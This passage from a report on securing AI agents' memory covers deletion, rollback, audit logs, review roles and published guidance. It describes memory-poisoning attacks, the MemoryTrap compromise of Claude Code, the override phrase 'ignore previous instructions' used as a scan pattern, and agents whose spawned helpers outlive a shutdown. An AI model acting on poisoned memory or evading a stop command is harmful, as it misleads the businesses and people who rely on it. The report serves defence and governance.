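Suppose Owen, a driver at Marsh Timber, asked the wholesaler on 10 October to delete his mobile number, and staff did so. The snapshot from 30 September still contains the number. Restoring that snapshot on 20 October would put the number back into the agent's memory, and perhaps nobody would notice until the agent used it.

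This is why the rollback formula includes Pₜ. After loading the snapshot, the harness has to repeat every deletion made since then before the agent can read anything. It also has to reapply later access changes, so that an employee who has left a confidential project doesn't regain access to its notes.

For this to work, the list of deletions has to survive the rollback. VMG therefore leaves the audit history unchanged when it rolls back live memory. The list should identify Owen's entry by a reference, without repeating his number. It also has to cover summaries and profiles that included the number. Lin and colleagues propose asking the same test questions before the deletion, after it and after a restoration, because a system could pass after the deletion but fail after the restoration.

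### Deleting what the agent derived

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found in *Forget the Lineage* that ordinary deletion can leave data behind even when the agent no longer recalls it. They gave 60 messages, some containing secrets, to Mem0, then searched for the related memories and deleted them. Mem0 removed 20 memories, but six secrets remained in its history database, which keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

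Their own system, LinEra, makes deleted items unreadable without having to find every copy. It encrypts each item with a separate key. A message's key comes from a master key, while the key for a summary also depends on the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote that summary. In simplified form,

key(summary) = H(key(parent₁), …, key(parentₙ), r),

where H is a one-way function and r is a value that the master key produces for this summary alone. To forget a message, LinEra permanently changes the master key so that it can no longer produce that message's key. Without it, nobody can calculate the key for the summary or for anything later derived from the summary. This also makes old backups of those items unreadable, provided that no backup contains an earlier copy of the master key.

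Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and asked each system to forget them. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with every file and the current keys could still recover information about 70 of them. When each item had its own independent key, the attacker recovered 67, because the model had copied them into other memories. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none.

The drawback is that LinEra also erases memories that had nothing to do with the forgotten message, if the model saw that message while writing them. The amount depends on how much text the model reads at a time. The table shows what happened when the researchers forgot a random 1% of turns, meaning individual messages in the conversation:

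| How the agent wrote memories | Derived memories erased | Score before | Score after | Score after rewriting lost memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| From four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The score is F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. It covers only questions whose original evidence remained, so the drops reflect the loss of useful information that nobody asked the system to forget.

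If p is the share of turns forgotten and f is the number of turns behind a memory, the chance of losing that memory is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^f.

If p is 1%, this gives about 4% for a memory based on four turns and 63% for one based on 100. The session-based memories were based on an average of 181.5 turns each, because the model also read earlier memories when it wrote new ones.

This is a reason for the wholesaler to have the agent write notes from one email at a time instead of long weekly summaries. The four-turn method also produced better answers before anything was forgotten. However, it copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word, while the session-based method copied 60, so small notes without lineage tracking could make leaks worse. Rewriting the lost memories restored the scores, and took 57 short pieces of work with the four-turn method or 169 sessions with the session-based method.

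The largest model in these tests had 7 billion parameters, and a leading commercial model may copy secrets more or less often. LinEra cannot erase what a model learned in training, copies that left the system before the deletion request, or other messages that repeat the secret. It may also require changes to existing software. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts memories, so when the researchers added LinEra to it, only 3 of 130 memories remained after the deletion.

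### Facts that other records still imply

A secret can still be inferred from other records after every copy of it is deleted. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Deleting that statement leaves records of the contract, the firm's owner, her husband and his job, which together reveal the same fact. LinEra would not remove these records, because the agent did not derive them from the deleted statement.

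Let D be the messages that state the secret, and let each S be a smallest set of other records that together imply it. A deletion X succeeds if

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S.

In words, it has to remove every direct statement and at least one record from each set that would give the secret away.

Zhang and colleagues built 456 fictional secrets into long conversations and tested five memory designs with four models. They tried to recover each secret by asking the agent about it in the ordinary way and by giving the same model all the surviving related records directly. After they deleted each disclosure and everything derived from it, the second method still recovered 85 to 99% of the secrets. They then let a model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty that the agent's search had returned, which left 39 to 76% recoverable.

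Asking the agent can therefore give false reassurance. In one configuration, ordinary questions recovered 10.3% of the secrets after this clean-up, while the surviving records gave away 44.3%. Ordinary questions missed at least

(44.3 − 10.3) ÷ 44.3 ≈ 77%

of the secrets that were still recoverable.

The search looked for text similar to the deletion request, and its twenty candidates contained only about half the relevant records. Ten deletions should otherwise have been enough, because breaking every set took only three on average. In a smaller test, widening the search to sixty candidates reduced recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. Following the names of people and firms from one record to the next might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

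The secrets and their trails were designed for the test, so these rates don't show how often real deletions fail. It also isn't always right to delete every record that implies a secret. The company needs its contract with the firm, even if the contract implies something an employee has asked the assistant to forget. The company could restrict who may search for the contract, and should tell the employee which related records remain.

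### Testing recovery before it is needed

Most memory benchmarks test whether an agent gives the right answer. Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (first version AOEP-v0) to test the stored state itself. The protocol presents a series of events and uses snapshots of the state to score whether it changed and recovered as required. For example, a deletion should also remove derived copies, and a summary should not have more authority than its sources.

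In a pilot, current memory wrappers, the software layers around a memory store, did not expose some of the fields needed for governance. Without those fields, a tester may be unable to establish who authorised an item or what came from it. The pilot is useful evidence about missing records, but it does not show how often deletion or rollback fails in deployed products.

A recovery feature can also run without having any effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found ten mechanisms in their own system that were correctly built and connected but did nothing, or gave no sign of whether they worked. One was meant to make memories fade according to how trusted they were. It ran for every fact without producing an error, but it changed nothing because it looked for the trust values in the wrong database table.

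The wholesaler can test for this by storing an invented phone number, letting the agent write a few summaries, and deleting the number. It would then search the database files and summaries for the number, ask the agent for it, restore an older snapshot, and search again. It should repeat the test after each update to the memory software.

### Audit records and the right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The UK has its own version of this right. Audit logs are meant to preserve information, so they may keep data that the organisation has to erase. The right has exceptions, including for data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The wholesaler may therefore have to keep an invoice for its tax records while erasing Owen's mobile number from the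 agent's memory.

Ameur and colleagues argue that LinEra helps with Article 17 because an operator can show that no key exists to read the deleted message or anything derived from it. They consider this stronger than a receipt saying the message was deleted. This is their own reading of the regulation, and they cite no decision or guidance from a data-protection authority. A proof about encryption can't settle whether unreadable encrypted data legally counts as erased.

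The conflict is smaller if the log doesn't contain the text of each memory. The log can hold a reference to the memory, its version, a time, its links to other items and the resulting action, while the text is stored separately so that staff can erase it. VMG allows this because its dependency records need not keep deleted content. The organisation's erasure policy still applies to whatever remains in the log.

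After such an erasure, the log could show that an item from one of Owen's messages influenced a delivery booking on 3 October, but not the item's content. This is probably acceptable for a booking, but an auditor checking a payment may need the exact account number. The wholesaler should therefore keep that number in the payment record, with its own retention period and access rules.

Even a log without text can reveal something about a person. If it contains an ordinary hash of a phone number, someone can hash every possible number until one matches. LinEra leaves each item's size, creation time and links readable, so an attacker can still see that a deleted item existed and how many other items were derived from it. Logs therefore need expiry dates and restricted access too.

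The wholesaler may want the fraudulent email as evidence against the thief. Instead of deleting it, staff can move it to a restricted case file that the agent cannot read and set a date to review whether they still need it.

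## Who reviews, and what published standards ask

Many of the controls described so far depend on someone deciding, for example, whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine or whether a skill is fit to use. Unless the wholesaler settles who makes each decision, the accounts team and the software company may each assume that the other checked the agent's memory settings.

### Dividing the work

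One possible division looks like this:

| Role | At the wholesaler | What it decides | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source owner | Head of purchasing, for the supplier database | Who may write to the source and which agents may read it | Any agent's access to the source |
| Agent owner | Head of accounts | What the agent is for and which actions need approval | The agent |
| Security | IT manager | Whether the agent's sources, tools and memory are safe in combination | The agent, a source or a skill |
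| Privacy | Data protection lead | Which personal data the agent may save, and for how long | The saving or use of personal data |
| Platform team | Staff who run the harness | How to put approved settings into effect | Every agent on the harness |
| Outside supplier | The company that rents out the agent | Defaults, updates and the records customers get | The whole service |

A small firm won't have six people for this, and one person can hold several roles as long as nobody approves their own changes. The people in these roles also have to keep each other informed. For example, the head of purchasing has to consult the agent's owner before letting suppliers edit their own bank details, because that change calls for a full review of the invoice agent.

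The supplier keeps some responsibility after the sale. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Its advice on designing agents is mainly for developers, while its advice on deploying and running them is for both vendors and operators.

Customers also cannot fix some faults themselves. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, adds detail on MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code described earlier. A programmer copied a repository, and Claude Code detected missing packages and suggested installing them. Once the programmer agreed, the malicious code reached the agent's memory, its system prompt and its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in its work. The effects carried over to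 other projects and survived restarts, though the programmer had agreed only to the installation. Anthropic closed the main route in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt.

Other controls need work from both the vendor and the customer. According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), customers' security teams can see when an assistant's memory changes and build alerts on those events. The customer has to decide which changes deserve an alert. Microsoft also says memory comes under the same retention rules as email and documents. These rules set how long a company keeps a record, which may be years. An agent should probably stop relying on a supplier's delivery date within weeks, so the wholesaler would need a separate expiry rule for that.

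### Approving an agent and stopping it

For a change that needs a full review, the wholesaler could require approval from the owners of the agent and the source, the security team and, if the change involves personal data, the privacy team. The agent should have no say in the decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

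Stopping an agent should be easier than approving it. Any employee who sees it behaving strangely could be allowed to pause it, while only the agent's owner and security together could restart it. A needless pause might delay a few invoices, but waiting for a manager could let a fraudulent payment through. The wholesaler needs a manual way to pay invoices while the agent is paused, or staff will hesitate to pause it.

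A University of California, Berkeley profile for managing agent risks recommends automatic and manual shutdowns. It extends the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and both are voluntary. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that shutting down one agent does not stop the helpers it started or revoke the credentials it gave them. At the wholesaler, a pause would have to cancel scheduled tasks, hold unsent drafts, revoke credentials and block new writes to memory. Staff should practise the pause, since a stop command that works only from one computer can fail when it is needed, as Summer Yue found with her inbox.

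The article also criticises the profile's human checkpoints because some start only after a set time without supervision or a set number of calls to other software, when the agent may already have made the important decisions. It instead recommends approval before each sensitive action, as part of its author's own catalogue of 48 controls. The criticism is fair for time limits but weaker for another of the profile's triggers, a request outside the agent's permitted scope, because a harness can detect such a request before carrying it out.

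### Why the author needs a second reader

The person who writes a skill knows what each line is supposed to mean, but the agent has only the text to go on. Someone in accounts might write "use the supplier's latest bank details" with the supplier database in mind, but an agent might take the details from yesterday's email. A colleague who didn't write the skill is more likely to ask where the latest details should come from.

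The same applies to the author of a memory policy, who will tend to test it with the kinds of notes it was written to catch. Someone from purchasing, who knows how suppliers change their details, could try to get a false account number past it. Requiring a second approval also prevents a thief who takes over one employee's login from changing the policy alone.

An agent that writes a skill counts as its author, just as a person would. A second model can check the skill, as in Zep's service described earlier, but it may miss the same problems as the first. A person should therefore approve skills that can send email or prepare payments.

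The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend "separation of duties" between agents with different roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A company could follow that recommendation and still let one administrator both write and approve its memory policy.

A second approval takes time, which is a problem in an emergency. The wholesaler could let one person remove a permission or withdraw a skill immediately and have a colleague check the decision the next day. Adding a permission would always require approval from two people.

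### How much people can read

A second reader is practical for skills and policies because there are few of them. Memory is different. As an illustration, suppose a firm has 300 employees who each use an agent ten times a day, and the agent saves two notes each time. That makes

300 × 10 × 2 = 6,000

notes a day. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take 50 hours, or about seven people's working day.

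The firm can instead read more of the notes that could do more harm. If tier i has nᵢ notes, of which people read a share sᵢ at tᵢ hours each, the daily work is

Σ nᵢ sᵢ tᵢ.

With invented but plausible numbers, this gives:

| Kind of note | Notes a day | Share read | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, permissions and entries for shared memory | 60 | All | 3 minutes | 3.0 |
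| Other facts about customers, suppliers and staff | 540 | 1 in 20 | 1 minute | 0.5 |
| Preferences and routine details | 5,400 | 1 in 200 | 30 seconds | 0.2 |

Reviewers now need less than four hours a day and can spend longer on each important note. But the samples in the lower tiers will miss most individual attacks. If ten harmful notes fall into the middle tier in one day, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one is about

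1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

It is about 5% in the bottom tier. Sampling is better for finding rules that let through a whole class of bad notes.

Sorting the notes therefore matters more than reading them. If the software files the false note about Marsh Timber's bank account under routine details, a reviewer has a one in 200 chance of seeing it. Sorting by subject alone relies on a model's judgment, so the software should also use facts it can check, such as whether the note came from an outside email and which agents can read it.

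Limiting what notes can do also reduces how much review they need every day. For example, a payment tool could be restricted to account numbers from the supplier database.

Another option is to review a note when the agent recalls it. *OWASP ASI06*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists human review of high-risk recalls among the defences against memory poisoning. Agents never recall many of their notes, so there would be fewer reviews, and the reviewer could see how the agent would use the note. But the employee would have to wait, and the agent might have copied the note into a summary before the review.

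The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners similarly suggest classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve those with high stakes. Approval by agents alone would add little for the invoice agent if the approving agents shared its memory, because they would all see the same false account number.

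### What the published guidance asks

None of the main agent security documents discussed here is law. The six agencies' guidance is official advice. It appeared on 1 May and contains over 100 recommendations, according to *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. The firm notes that the advice may still influence what regulators expect.

OWASP (2025) published a voluntary list of the ten most critical risks for agents, with contributions from more than 100 experts and practitioners. The list includes entries on the supply chain (ASI04) and on memory and context poisoning (ASI06). OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, updated in August 2026, has an entry on hidden context exposure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection at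 the top of that list for the third time in a row, despite relatively few recorded cases. A high position therefore reflects practitioners' concern more than the number of recorded attacks.

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a voluntary AI governance framework. Its page on the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* links the framework to six of the ten entries, including ASI04 and ASI06. The links help a bank find related material, but a bank using the framework may still lack some of the controls OWASP recommends.

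The agencies and OWASP emphasise different things:

| Subject | Six agencies | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Consider how far to trust each source, and give instructions a clear order of priority | Keep secrets out of hidden context, and enforce access outside the model |
| Memory | Monitor the agent's use of it | Scan what the agent saves, separate users, record sources and limit retention |
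| Skills | Keep a registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions | Use signed manifests, curated registries and fixed versions of dependencies |
| Change | Expand access in phases, keep versions to return to, and audit privileges for drift | Look for suspicious memory updates, and be able to switch off compromised components |

#### Context

SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training-course version of OWASP's entry, defines hidden context as material that shapes the model's behaviour but that users are not meant to see, including system prompts, retrieved policies and tool definitions. Developers should assume that an attacker can discover all of it, so they should leave out passwords and keys and never rely on a rule staying secret. A thief who learns that the wholesaler's managers check payments above £5,000 can ask for £4,900,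 so a payment to a new account should need a check whatever its size.

The agencies suggest that agents themselves consider how trustworthy a source is, but they also ask for hard limits that an agent cannot override. Those limits bring their advice closer in practice to SecureFlag's, which is not to rely on the model to enforce access at all. SecureFlag's position fits the evidence better, since models often confuse who wrote a passage.

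#### Memory and skills

The agencies say that attackers can exploit memory and that operators should monitor it, but they set no rules for what an agent may save, how long it may keep a note or how to delete one. OWASP's ASI06 is much more specific, and it also warns against letting an agent's output re-enter trusted memory automatically, because a mistake could then reinforce itself.

The agencies ask for a list of approved tool versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. That is a concrete task, but they don't mention skill packages, and their advice on third-party components would not cover a skill that a colleague or the agent wrote. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's summary, lists signatures, fixed versions and sandboxes among the remedies under ASI04.

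#### Change

One of the agencies' scenarios shows why approving an agent's permissions once is not enough. A company gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, but reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to depend on the purchasing agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent was authorised to do all this.

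The agencies' most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would probably rule out an agent that reads suppliers' bank details and drafts payments. But the agencies also explain in the same guidance how to approve high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

### Controls with no agreed test

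An organisation can adopt all this advice and still not know whether its controls work. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, shows the difficulty by comparing OWASP's ASI06 guidelines with Biotrackr, an app he built that lets an agent analyse health data. The specification has nine guidelines, and the six below give no pass mark:

| ASI06 guideline | What Biotrackr does | Gap Velida found |
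|---|---|---|
| Protect stored data | Encrypts it and limits the agent to one database account | None at this level |
| Scan new memories | Passes every write through one point where a scan could go | It has no scan |
| Separate users and sessions | Stores each conversation separately | All sessions share a cache of tool results |
| Limit access and retention | Requires a login and expires cached results within an hour | Conversations never expire |
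| Record sources and detect anomalies | Saves times, roles and the names of tools | It sends no alerts about unusual activity |
| Keep the agent's output out of trusted memory | Doesn't save raw tool results | Earlier answers return when a user reopens a conversation |

Velida says Biotrackr meets the guideline in the last row by design, but also points out that a mistake in an old answer could influence a new one. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the app passes.

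By contrast, the guideline on scanning is easy to satisfy with a weak scan. Velida suggests searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but notes that an AI classifier would give stronger protection. A company that used only the phrase search could say that it scans every write, yet the search would not stop a note such as "Marsh Timber has a new bank account". A useful test would have to set maximums for both the share of harmful notes that the scan lets through and the share of useful notes that it blocks.

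The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that many existing evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". That is true of broad claims such as "this agent resists memory poisoning", but narrower checks are already possible. An auditor can check whether a skill's hash matches the approved one, whether a deleted phone number is still in the database, or whether an employee in sales can fetch an accounts note by its identifier. But without an agreed set of such checks, two suppliers can each report a pass after running different ones.

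### Evidence of adoption

Figures on how organisations govern their agents often come from companies that sell products for doing so. Token Security, a security company, commissioned an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance. TechInformed reports that 82% of enterprises in the survey had AI agents they did not know about, and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the previous year. Both percentages also depend on definitions, since an "incident" could mean anything from a failed task to a theft.

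The first figure matters even if it is too high, because nobody can own, review or stop an agent that the organisation doesn't know it has. TechInformed also cites a forecast by Gartner, a research firm, that up to 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, compared with under 5% in 2025. Neither source measures how many companies control their agents' memory or skills.

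Velida's review covers one side project with one user, so it can't show how common the gaps it found are. It is still informative in a way the survey isn't, because it lists each control and what is missing. A company could do the same for its own agents by measuring how many have a named owner, how many installed skills match an approved version, and how long staff take to find and delete a test memory. An outside auditor could repeat those measurements.

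### Whether to make controls compulsory

One argument for binding rules is that an agent can harm people who never chose to use it. Marsh Timber went unpaid because of a false note in the memory of the wholesaler's agent, and Owen never chose to have his phone number stored there. The right to erasure gives Owen some protection, but a supplier waiting for its money has no comparable right to see how its customer's agent is configured. Voluntary advice also gives an advantage to firms that avoid the cost of following it, and a small customer may have little power to demand better records from a large software company.

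Large buyers may have more influence. TechInformed expects security, legal and procurement teams to be stricter about products with broad default permissions or poor audit records. Mayer Brown advises organisations to consider the agencies' recommendations when they manage risks through contracts. A supplier that improves its audit records for a bank might then offer them to all its customers, but it is not obliged to.

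The case against detailed rules is that the technology and the advice are both changing quickly. OWASP's previous list had an entry on system prompt leaks, which the 2026 edition broadened to all hidden context. A law based on the older entry could have left out tool definitions. A law that required companies to check memories in the system prompt would have missed the memories that Claude Code has kept elsewhere since its fix. Companies might also spend their effort on an outdated check because an inspector asks about it. The agencies say that the relevant standards are immature.

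This argument is strong against rules that prescribe a technique, such as a particular scanner. It is much weaker against duties to name an owner for each agent, keep a working way to stop the agent, record changes to its memory and tell customers before changing how the agent works. These duties would still make sense if memory moved to a different part of the software, and an inspector could check compliance now. A legal requirement to resist memory poisoning would be harder to justify until there is an agreed way to measure resistance.
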